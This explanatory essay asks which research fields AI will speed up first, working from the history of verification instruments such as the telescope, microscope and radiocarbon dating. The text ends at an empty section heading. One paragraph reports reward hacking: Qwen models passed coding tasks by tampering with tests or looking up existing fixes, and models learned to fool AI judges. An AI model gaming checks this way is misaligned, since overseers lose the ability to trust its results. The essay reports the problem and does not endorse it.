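# Forecasting which research fields AI speeds up first from the history of verification instruments

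## What is a verification instrument, and why might it set a field's pace?

A verification instrument is a device, method, dataset or procedure that lets researchers find out whether a claim is right. Radiocarbon dating, for example, lets an archaeologist test a guess that a piece of charcoal is 5,000 years old by measuring how much of its radioactive carbon has decayed. Another example is a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Some fields sped up a lot after acquiring such an instrument, while others hardly changed. This difference has begun to matter because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and hypotheses faster than people can check them. If checking limits the pace of research, AI should first speed up the fields that can already check claims well.

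Many scientific instruments are used for discovery rather than verification. Sorbonne Université's *Active-Passive Instruments* describes telescopes and microscopes as devices that revealed phenomena nobody had suspected. A blind prediction contest is used for verification. In the contests for protein structure, entrants predict the shapes of molecules that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and the organisers compare the predictions with the measurements to see who was right. Many instruments do both jobs, depending on who is using them and for what. Galileo used his telescope to find moons around Jupiter that no one was looking for. He also saw Venus pass through a full set of phases, which ruled out the old model in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun.

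### Generation and verification

Generation is producing a candidate answer, and verification is checking whether it is right. Either can take far more work than the other. AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both cases.

A sudoku takes a while to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules. Anyone can check a finished grid in under a minute, and a computer can do it almost instantly.

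A computer program falls in the middle. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is tedious and sometimes takes as long as writing it. But once someone has written a good set of tests, which specify the output expected for each input, checking a new version takes seconds. Wei calls this front-loading, and the term fairly describes what most verification instruments do: someone does a lot of work once so that every later check is quick. But tests check only what their author thought to test. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much this matters. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even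 after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some good human work. The result shows how often code can pass its tests without being good enough to accept, but the figure is no guide to what current systems can do, because the AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback.

Wei's example of a diet hypothesis, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes five seconds to generate, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

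### Two routes from cheap checking to faster research

Fast checking can speed up a field because people waste less effort on wrong ideas. Suppose one idea in ten is right, and a laboratory needs a year of work on each to find out. It will spend about ten years per success. If the same laboratory had a reliable two-week test, it would spend twenty weeks on testing, then one year on the idea that passed. This mechanism doesn't depend on AI and would have worked as well in 1950 as it does now.

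AI makes verification matter more, though. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) points out that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making verification correspondingly easier. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that a flood of hypotheses could slow science down if researchers have no reliable way to check them at scale. Ryan Cory-Wright, a co-author of that paper, adds in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that small undetected errors can compound into years of wasted work.

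The other, newer route is to train the AI with a check that is easy to run. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, the check scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards what scored well. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

At each step the procedure took 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, coding and logic, and had the model attempt each one 16 times. A computer then scored the 512 attempts using simple rules. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For a coding problem, the computer ran the model's program against a set of tests. The score gave equal weight to the result and to whether the response followed the required format, and nobody graded the quality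 of the reasoning.

The adjustment came next. For each question the procedure compared every attempt with the other fifteen, using the formula

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

where r is the attempt's own score and A, the "advantage", sets how strongly to push the model towards that attempt or away from it. Leaving the format score aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes somewhat more likely to produce reasoning like the first kind, and two further terms in the calculation stop it from changing too much at once. If all 16 attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question.

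The procedure then repeated these steps 10,400 times. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The speed of checking matters so much here because that run needed about 5.3 million scored attempts. A person who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need ten years. Testing the diet claim the same way would take millions of diet trials, which is infeasible. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that the AI must be able to practise, so it has to be possible to start again from scratch many times (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). The diet claim doesn't meet this condition, because someone who has spent ten years eating bison and broccoli cannot start again.

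### Verifier's law

Wei generalized this reasoning into his verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made a similar argument earlier. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Wei added a breakdown of "verifiable" into five properties. The sudoku, the program and the diet compare on them roughly as follows.

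| Property | Sudoku | Program with tests | Diet claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests go | Partly; people value weight, health and pleasure differently |
| Fast: one check takes seconds | Yes | Usually | No, years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Barely; every diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Yes | Only for what the tests cover | Weakly; effects are small and people cheat |
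| Continuous reward: answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by counting broken rules | Yes, by share of tests passed | In principle, by size of effect |

In July 2025 he also predicted that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved within "the next few years". His example was the geometry puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, had worked on puzzles of this type.

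The prediction is hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that a problem still unsolved in 2030 was never solvable. Wei's main evidence for the law also has a weakness. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set for it, and that most of these are easy to check. But as he correctly notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore includes very few hard-to-check tasks and cannot show that AI does worse on them. The stronger argument for the law is mechanical and rests on how many scored attempts a training run uses.

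A field is also made up of many different tasks. A chemist's working week includes some tasks that a computer can score and many that it cannot. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explicitly moves from tasks to fields. It suggests that disciplines may speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove their bottlenecks in validation. A bottleneck is the step that limits the overall pace when other steps get faster. The suggestion is plausible, but it is a further claim that Wei's law does not establish.

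### Cheap checks and decisive checks

There is a more basic objection, which is that a cheap check may not settle anything. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put it in a formula for the effective cost of verification:

C_eff = c / κ

The effective cost of checking a claim is c/κ, where c is the raw cost and κ (kappa), a number above 0 and at most 1, represents how decisive the evidence is. Under this framework, the evidence should also be compressible, meaning roughly that others can check it without repeating all the work. A major mathematical proof may take experts months to check, so c is large, but κ is close to 1 because the check settles the matter. A noisy study of human subjects can be both expensive and indecisive. A computer simulation may have a tiny c, but κ is tiny too if the simulation leaves out the mechanism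 that matters in the real world. To use invented numbers, a proof that takes 300 hours to check, with κ at 1, has an effective cost of 300 hours, while a three-hour simulation with κ at 0.005 has an effective cost of 600. Nobody can measure κ directly, so the formula is better for ranking cases than for measuring them.

You and colleagues define verification pressure as the number of claims arriving, times the effective effort needed to check each, divided by the community's capacity for checking. While pressure stays at 1 or below, reviewers can check every claim. Above that, the share they check falls to one divided by the pressure. So if AI triples the number of claims in a field that was only just keeping up, and nothing else changes, reviewers check a third of them and judge the rest on appearances.

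A researcher who can run a check thousands of times still loses much of the potential gain if the check is imperfect. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) works through the case of generating N candidates and keeping the one the check rates highest. The expected gain in true quality equals the gain from a perfect check multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the check's ratings and true quality. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the imperfect check achieved 50.2% of the full gain. Because the best of N improves very slowly as N grows, a perfect check would achieve the same gain with fewer than twenty candidates if quality follows a normal distribution.

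Drug discovery may show how much a field's pace depends on the quality of its tests. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that laboratory methods for making and screening possible drugs became much cheaper and faster, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screening test's results and the eventual results in patients can offset a tenfold, even a hundredfold, change in the number of candidates screened. They hypothesize that the industry's tests became less predictive on average even as they became cheaper. The model can't rule out other changes over those sixty years as causes, but it does show that less predictive tests could have had an effect large enough to explain the rise in cost.

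Training an AI against an instrument adds a problem that ordinary science mostly avoids, because the model adapts to the check. Charcoal doesn't change in response to radiocarbon dating, but a model trained by reinforcement learning will learn to exploit any gap between scoring well and being right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that their models learned to pass coding tasks by looking up the original fix online or tampering with the tests. After the team screened out badly designed tasks and began to monitor the models' behaviour, the share of tasks "solved" by such tricks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. DeepSeek had avoided using a second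 AI model to score reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to fool such judges. An instrument can therefore save human researchers a lot of wasted effort and still be poorly suited to training an AI.

### Three levels of acceleration

Whether a field has sped up depends on which of three levels of progress one measures. The first is research tasks, such as writing code, running a simulation or proposing a molecule. The second is accepted results, which are findings that specialists in the field have checked and taken up. A verification instrument helps specialists check whether a finding is correct, but they also judge whether it is new and whether it matters. The third is practical outcomes, such as drugs that patients can take.

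Imagine a field that develops battery materials. Before AI, its researchers propose and simulate 100 candidate materials a month. With AI, they manage 1,000. Its laboratories can still make and test only 20 a month, but AI picks those 20 a little better, so the number that work rises from one a month to two. Battery manufacturers want five years of ageing tests before they change a product, and they can test only two new materials a year, so the batteries on sale improve no faster than before for at least five years. Over that period, AI has sped the field up tenfold if we count tasks, twofold if we count accepted results, and not at all if we look at the batteries on sale.

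Software already shows something similar. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at later stages, where they estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort. Automated tests mean that checking software takes about as little effort as checking work in any field outside mathematics.

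## How much scientific progress can be traced to new instruments?

Nobel Prizes offer a rough way to count how often a new instrument led to a breakthrough, because the committees state which discovery they are rewarding and the winners' papers describe how they made it. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) collected all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022. He classed 149 of them (28%) as new methods or tools and the rest as experimental or theoretical findings. He also picked out ten tools that had each led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries.

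| Tool | Year and inventor | What it does | Fields that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912, Max von Laue | Shows how atoms are arranged in a crystal | Chemistry, physics, materials science, biomedicine |
| Ultracentrifuge | 1924, Theodor Svedberg | Separates tiny particles by spinning them | Chemistry, biology, medicine |
| Modern statistics | 1925, Ronald Fisher | Guides the design and analysis of experiments | All |
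| Particle accelerator | 1929, Ernest Lawrence | Drives charged particles to high speed | Particle physics, nuclear medicine |
| Electrophoresis | 1930, Arne Tiselius | Separates molecules by electric charge | Chemistry, biology |
| Electron microscope | 1933, Ernst Ruska | Magnifies things too small for light to show | Biology, medicine, physics |
| Partition chromatography | 1941, Archer Martin and Richard Synge | Separates the substances in a mixture | Chemistry, biology |
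| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1946, Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell | Reveals molecular structure through atomic nuclei | Chemistry, physics, biology, medicine |
| Maser and laser | 1954, Charles Townes | Produces concentrated microwaves or light | Physics, computer science, astronomy, medicine |
| Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) | 1985, Kary Mullis | Copies a small DNA sample millions of times | Medicine, genetics, biochemistry |

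Only Fisher's statistics is mainly a verification instrument. It lets researchers judge whether a difference, such as one between two plots of wheat, is larger than chance would produce. The other nine are used for both discovery and checking, so Krauss's figures cover instruments in general, and the share of progress that comes from better checking must be smaller than those figures.

Most of the ten tools were invented to get around the limits of an older one. Svedberg built his ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope revealed too little about small particles. His doctoral student Tiselius found the ultracentrifuge limiting too, and invented electrophoresis. The maser is an exception, because Townes had no particular use in mind for it. The inventors were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for other prizewinners, and 40% were professors, compared with 69% of other prizewinners.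 Eight of the ten tools came from people trained in more than one field, compared with 54% of other prizewinning discoveries. Six cost less than $1,000 in today's money to get working for the first time. Lawrence spent about $25 on his first accelerator.

With only ten discoveries, though, that difference may be luck, because ten drawn at random from the other prizewinners would include at least eight by people with such mixed training about 9% of the time. If the pattern is real, it makes forecasting from the invention of tools harder, because a $25 device built by a 28-year-old does not show up in research budgets.

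### Differences between fields, and the wait for results

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, had earlier combined the 533 prizewinning discoveries with 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. The discoverers made observations in 94% of the 761 cases, tested a hypothesis in 81% and ran an experiment in 75%. About half of the Nobel discoveries in astronomy, and in economics and the social sciences, lacked at least one of these steps, compared with a quarter in physics. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, so new instruments in astronomy usually improve observation rather than testing.

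Krauss also reports that every Nobel discovery required a "sophisticated" method or instrument, and he concludes that science cannot progress without them. But he counts mathematics as such a method, so even Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes, which involved no observation, qualifies. Almost any discovery would meet this definition, so the result was bound to be close to 100%.

In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss studied more than 750 major discoveries and found reports of a lucky moment in about one in six. He argues that most of this luck came from looking through a new tool for the first time, as when an improved microscope revealed cells and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. These discoveries came "shortly after" the tool, and other people with the same tool could have made them.

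The wait between a new instrument and a discovery that depends on it can be very short or last decades. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, the same year they finished upgrading the detectors. X-ray diffraction dates from 1912, but Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA only in 1953. The randomised trial is the most relevant example because it is a verification instrument. Medical researchers ran the first modern one in 1948, but economists, in a neighbouring field, took up the method in earnest only in the early 2000s. A forecaster has to start from the tool, rather than from the discovery as Krauss does, and may wait a long time for results.

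### Counting the same prizes differently

An earlier count by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald produced a very different figure. In *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012), he sorted the 77 Nobel awards in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 into 63 contributions to method (82%) and 14 to theory. Method's share was 91% in medicine, 85% in chemistry and 71% in physics, which has a reputation for prizing theory.

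The two counts cover different years, but most of the gap between 82% and Krauss's 28% comes from different definitions. Greenwald used only two categories, so nearly all experimental findings counted as method. His list puts the 2011 physics prize under method, for example, although the winners used existing technology to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He estimates that 29% of the method awards were for clever use of an existing method. That leaves about 45 of the 77 awards (58%) for creating a new method. Greenwald did all the sorting himself, and another judge would surely have classified some awards differently. Any figure from roughly a quarter to four-fifths is defensible, depending on what counts as an instrument.

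Greenwald's paper also contains some evidence about checking in particular. He listed 13 prominent disputes between theories in cognitive and social psychology that researchers had repeatedly tried to settle with supposedly crucial experiments. The disputes were 44 years old on average, and he judged that only one was over. In that one, experimenters had argued since 1971 about whether people who rotate an object in their minds turn something like a picture or manipulate something more like a description. In Greenwald's view, brain scans and magnetic stimulation of the brain settled it around 2000 in favour of the picture. He thought two or three others might be nearing an end, one through brain imaging and another through a new mathematical technique for telling the rival theories apart. He chose disputes he knew about, and long disputes are better known than short ones, so the 44-year average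 doesn't show how long disputes in psychology usually last. Still, these disputes lasted even though psychologists had plenty of theories and experiments, as one would expect if a lack of decisive tests were holding the field back.

### Ideas or tools?

Historians and scientists were debating the role of instruments long before anyone tried to measure it by counting prizes. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described science as advancing in jumps, when one framework of ideas, or paradigm, replaces another. In essays published in 1984, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, by contrast, argued that new laboratory techniques often come out of craft work with little theory to guide it, and then open up new science and new technology. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that revolutions driven by ideas explain old things in new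 ways, while those driven by tools reveal new things that need explaining. He counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in five hundred years, and seven driven by ideas.

Molecular biology is a good case for Dyson's side. *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* (Jogalekar, 2010) traces it to physicists who were working on something else. Isidor Rabi was studying beams of particles in magnetic fields when he found the effect behind NMR. John Randall improved radar during the war, then turned to biology and brought Franklin and Maurice Wilkins to King's College London. Without X-ray diffraction and NMR, biologists could not have found out the shape of a protein, however good their ideas.

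Dyson credited the historian Peter Galison with the best account of tool-driven science, but Galison's position is milder than Dyson's. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors, he treats theory, experiment and instrument-making as partly independent traditions whose turning points often come at different times. He also shows that instruments shaped what physicists accepted as proof. Physicists who used cloud chambers, which make particle tracks visible, might be persuaded by a single clear photograph, while those who used electronic counters wanted statistics.

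Einstein is a weaker example of scientific progress that came from tools. Jogalekar, following Galison, points out that Einstein worked in Bern, a centre of clockmaking, and suggests that the problem of synchronising station clocks contributed to the theory of relativity. That problem may have helped Einstein form the theory, but the clocks provided no evidence that it was correct.

Some scientific advances start from theory, without a new instrument to prompt them. In 1972 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa worked out that explaining a known asymmetry in particle physics required at least three families of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Physicists at the time had evidence for only three individual quarks. Experiments confirmed the explanation almost three decades later, and the pair shared the 2008 Nobel Prize. Theory has also guided the building of instruments. Physicists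 predicted the neutrino, a particle that hardly interacts with anything, well before Frederick Reines detected one. The quark case still fits the idea that the speed of progress depends on how quickly results can be checked, because two people found the answer long before their colleagues could fully verify it.

Krauss has also used his data to argue against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries and none of the major methods, and concludes that science is cumulative. A Kuhnian might answer that such a list could be expected to give this result, because its compilers chose what today's scientists still admire. The theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston dominated chemistry for much of the eighteenth century, but nobody includes it among the hundred greatest discoveries.

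### The instruments that changed nothing

Selection on success is also a problem for any forecast based on prizes. Prize data can show what share of breakthroughs relied on a new instrument, but a forecaster needs to know what share of new instruments lead to a breakthrough. Calculating that share requires counting the instruments that did not.

Suppose we have 1,000 "field-decades", each covering one field for ten years. Progress surges in 50 of them, and 45 of those 50 have a new instrument. A historian of breakthroughs would attribute 90% of the surges to instruments. The two invented histories below fit this finding equally well.

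| | Instruments are rare | Instruments are common |
|---|---|---|
| Field-decades with a new instrument | 60 | 900 |
| Of these, how many surged | 45 (75%) | 45 (5%) |
| Field-decades without one | 940 | 100 |
| Of these, how many surged | 5 (0.5%) | 5 (5%) |

We can't tell from prize records whether a new instrument is a good sign that a field is about to take off. It is an excellent sign if new instruments are rare, but worthless if they are common, because fields without one then surge just as often. Krauss acknowledges in *Discovery tools* that many new methods fail and that "we only see methods that make it into publications", yet he concludes that once someone develops a major new tool, the likelihood of discoveries "rises sharply". That may well be true, but his comparison of prizewinning tools with other prizewinning discoveries can't establish it.

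Some evidence suggests that new methods are common. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a classifier to identify papers whose main contribution is a method among more than 3 million articles published between 1980 and 2019. Such papers made up between 30% and 50% of the total at every level of citation, from the most cited 1% to the least cited 1%. They conclude that science depends heavily on methods. But the result also suggests that presenting a new method is a weak predictor of how often a paper is cited. Even if the share were 50% in the top 1% and 30% in the bottom 1%, the widest gap those ranges allow, learning that a paper presents a new method would raise the odds of its being in the top 1% rather than the bottom 1% by a factor of only 1.7.

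The figure probably understates the value of a major tool, because citations are a crude measure and small improvements to statistical techniques are counted alongside inventions like the electron microscope. But a forecaster in 1933 would have had to know in advance which new tool would be the major one. The share of methods papers doubled over the period, from about 20% to 40%, yet Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists reported in 2020 that research productivity had been falling for decades. New methods may have kept it from falling further, but these trends don't fit a simple rule that more tools mean faster progress.

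A better denominator would come from listing all the tools in a field, including the forgotten ones, and tracking their use over time. Duck, Nenadic and colleagues (2016) came close to this for biomedical databases and software in *A Survey of Bioinformatics Database and Software Usage through Mining the Literature*. They searched a large archive of papers for every mention of these tools and found that trends in use differed between bioinformatics, biology and medicine. Bioinformatics specialists emphasize building new resources, but whether a field speeds up depends on whether biologists and doctors then adopt them.

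### Tools that appeared or vanished by accident

Another way around the problem is to study natural experiments, in which some researchers gained or lost a tool for reasons unrelated to how promising their work was.

In November 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox 360 games console. Hackers soon released software that let other computers use the device. Engineers who had been writing complicated programs to track movement in three dimensions could now use the Kinect for much of that work. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, studied the effects using difference-in-differences. This method measures how much the affected group's output changed, then subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same years to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

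Computer scientists and electrical engineers produced more research after the Kinect arrived, and they moved into more varied topics, further from their earlier work. Established motion-sensing researchers gained, but people from outside that area gained more. One outsider, who had worked on sound waves, went on to combine audio with video to detect seizures in infants. The gains among established researchers are evidence against the worry that a tool that automates a specialist's task will simply push the specialist out. Some selection on success remains, however, because Furman and Teodoridis had good reason to study the Kinect rather than one of the many gadgets that laboratories ignored.

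Damage from fires and floods is closer to random. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. It matches each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere, for a total of 488 people. After the damage, the affected scientists published 16% less than their matches, or 18% less when papers were weighted by impact, and they had not recovered twenty years later. Their output of papers in the top 5% by quality fell about twice as much as their output in the bottom half. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage showed almost no decline, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

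Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. The lasting harm came from losing things they had made or collected themselves. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz in 2002, one scientist said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Researchers in very old laboratories who lost only standard equipment even became more productive afterwards, presumably because they replaced it with newer models.

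*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the loss of equipment from the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities with the loss of people from the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies across departments), and the effect faded. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that effect lasted. Baruffaldi and Gaessler reconcile this with their own result by noting that a department can rebuild and hire, while an individual cannot easily get back 14 years of work.

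These effects are real but modest. A 16% drop is serious for a career, but it falls far short of showing that discovery is impossible without the right tools. The estimates also come from single laboratories and departments. When a fire destroys one group's instrument, groups elsewhere still have theirs, so the whole field may lose less than 16%. The gain from an instrument that is new to everyone could be much larger.

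All three studies measured what researchers published, and none separated tools for checking from tools for producing something new. Of the earlier work that Baruffaldi and Gaessler review, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern's 2011 study of biological resource centres comes closest to a test of verification. These centres store and certify cell lines and microbes, so a laboratory repeating an experiment can be confident it is using the same material as the original. Furman and Stern found that the centres make follow-on research easier. This may be partly because researchers can trust and check other people's results, and partly because they don't have to grow the cells themselves.

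## Why did new instruments speed up some fields and not others?

The telescope and the microscope both came from the craft of grinding glass lenses, and both appeared in Europe within about twenty years of 1600. The telescope changed astronomy within a few years, while doctors took more than two centuries to make much use of the microscope. This contrast, along with the histories of radiocarbon dating, DNA sequencing and brain imaging, suggests some of what an instrument needs to speed up a field.

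### The telescope and the microscope

Before 1609, astronomers could test a theory of the planets only against positions measured by eye. They could not use positions alone to choose between Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there, because they could adjust either one to fit. With a good telescope, anyone could see on one clear night whether Jupiter had companions, and find out over several months whether Venus went through a full set of phases.

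Galileo announced Jupiter's moons in March 1610. In *Replication or Monopoly?*, Biagioli counts nine months until astronomers commonly accepted Galileo's claims. For about two of those months, Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, built his own telescope and saw the moons by the end of May. Johannes Kepler saw them in late August, Thomas Harriot in England in October, and two observers in France in November. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed them on 17 December.

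They managed this with almost no help from Galileo. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who were not going to compete with him, and turned down Kepler, who had to use one meant for the Elector of Cologne. Galileo's book didn't explain how to grind the lenses or mention the diaphragm he put over the front lens to sharpen the image. No other maker's telescopes had a diaphragm until the end of 1610, according to *Galileo knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope revised* (2013). Biagioli argues that Galileo acted as though checking his claims were easy, and worried mainly that other people would make the next discovery first. Santini's success supports Biagioli against historians who have argued that seeing what Galileo saw took rare skill or a trained eye.

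Observers who saw the same thing did not always agree about it. The Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope* recounts that Christoph Clavius, the senior Jesuit mathematician, accepted the moons of Jupiter but long refused to accept that our own Moon had mountains. The early telescope also could not settle some questions. The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system, but they fitted Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, equally well. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in 1729, when James Bradley reported a tiny yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars. That question took astronomers more than a century to settle, although they had settled a closely related one in nine months.

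The microscope also began well, though more slowly. In October 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, wrote to the Royal Society in London about "little animals" in water where he had soaked peppercorns. By his own later calculation the smallest were less than three thousandths of a millimetre long, so they must have been bacteria. According to Lane's *The unseen world* (2015), the Society asked for his method, but Leeuwenhoek refused and instead sent signed testimony from eight respectable gentlemen, including a minister and a notary. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observation and failed. Robert Hooke failed twice, then succeeded in late 1677, showed the animals to the assembled fellows and published his technique. The first confirmation took about thirteen months, compared with about two for Jupiter's moons.

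After that, microscopy lost momentum because biology lacked a microscope that people other than Leeuwenhoek could use and trust. His single-lens microscopes gave the clearest image, but they were tiny, and Hooke found that they strained his eyes. Most people preferred compound microscopes, which use two or more lenses and at that time blurred the image and fringed it with colour. Some users reported seeing miniature humans crouching in semen, which hurt the instrument's reputation. In the 1750s the taxonomist Linnaeus put all the microbes into a single group of worms, which he named *Chaos*. Biologists rediscovered most of Leeuwenhoek's findings about 150 years after he made them, though his instrument had been good enough all along. In 1981 Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's original specimens in the Royal Society's library, photographed them through one of the surviving microscopes,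 and showed that it could resolve details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister provided microscope lenses that removed most of the blur and false colour, according to the Bath Medical Museum. Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena had made more than 1,000 microscopes by 1866, when he hired the physicist Ernst Abbe. *The History and Innovations of Blood Vessel Anastomosis* reports that Abbe's calculations let the firm make standardised lenses in quantity. In 1876 Robert Koch proved that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. In MIT's *Tiny organisms, huge implications for people*, the writer Thomas Levenson says "almost exactly 200 years" passed between discovering bacteria and proving that they matter.

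Poor lenses explain only part of that gap. According to the Bath museum, many physicians blamed disease on bad air or unbalanced humours and saw no logical connection between the microscopic world and their patients. Microscopes alone could not have shown that bacteria cause disease, because a bacterium seen in a sick animal might be a result of the disease. To show that a bacterium caused anthrax, Koch had to grow it outside the body and then use it to give mice the disease.

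Knowing the cause of a disease didn't supply a cure, either. Surgeons benefited early because Joseph Lister, the lens-maker's son, was already using carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds in 1865. But after Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, doctors had no effective drug against it until streptomycin in the 1940s. In January 1891 a London physician, Frank Wethered, wrote in *The Microscope in Medicine* that Koch's latest discovery had vindicated bacteriology "once and for all". He almost certainly meant tuberculin, Koch's new remedy for tuberculosis. Tuberculin didn't cure the disease, though doctors still use it to test for infection.

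### Radiocarbon dating and tree rings

Until 1949 archaeologists had no direct way to date most of prehistoric Europe. They started from Egypt, where written lists of kings go back to about 3000 BC, and worked outwards by matching styles of pottery, tombs and metalwork from one region to the next. The method relied on the assumption that new ideas had spread from the Near East into Europe, so it was of little use for testing whether they had.

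Willard Libby's group in Chicago offered a way out. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14 from their surroundings and stop when they die, after which half of it decays about every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures the fraction F that remains, compared with a modern standard, and calculates

t = −8033 × ln F

The constant comes from an older estimate of the half-life, 5,568 years, which laboratories still use to keep their results comparable. If 60% of the carbon-14 remains, t is about 4,100 "radiocarbon years" before 1950, or roughly 2150 BC. An early measurement used several grams of carbon and occupied the counter for a day or more. Since the late 1970s, laboratories have also been able to count the carbon-14 atoms directly, which takes about a thousandth as much material. A date now costs a few hundred dollars.

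Many of the first radiocarbon dates for Europe were older than archaeologists expected, and not everyone believed them. In 1959 the British prehistorian Stuart Piggott rejected a date of around 2600 BC for Durrington Walls, near Stonehenge, as archaeologically unacceptable. Meanwhile, radiocarbon dates for Egyptian objects whose ages were well established from historical records were coming out centuries too young, because the formula treated the proportion of carbon-14 in the air as constant when it has varied over time.

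Tree rings provided the correction. Bristlecone pines in California live for thousands of years, and researchers had extended their ring record further back, without gaps, by matching the ring patterns of living trees with those of dead wood. Each ring has a known calendar year. Hans Suess measured the carbon-14 in the rings and in 1967 published a curve for converting radiocarbon years into calendar years. Testing an instrument in this way, against cases whose answer is known by other means, is called calibration. On the modern curve, the sample with 60% of its carbon-14 left dates from between about 2850 and 2570 BC, at least four centuries earlier than the formula gives.

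The correction moved Europe's dates back but left Egypt's unchanged, because Egypt's chronology came from written records. In *Before Civilization* (1973), the archaeologist Colin Renfrew explained that the great stone tombs of Brittany were more than a thousand years older than the pyramids, so their builders could not have been imitating Egypt. The full effect on European prehistory therefore came 24 years after the instrument was invented, but only six years after it was calibrated.

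Radiocarbon dating still can't answer some questions. Between about 800 and 400 BC the carbon-14 level changed so that samples from anywhere in those four centuries give nearly the same reading, and a more precise measurement doesn't help. Archaeologists can sometimes get round this by dating a series of rings from one timber, or by combining many dates in a statistical model. Dates also can't show whether new people brought a new style of pottery or the locals copied it. Archaeologists needed another instrument, ancient DNA, to study that. In 2015 it showed that people from the steppe north of the Black Sea had migrated into Europe in large numbers about 5,000 years ago.

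### Cheap DNA and expensive drugs

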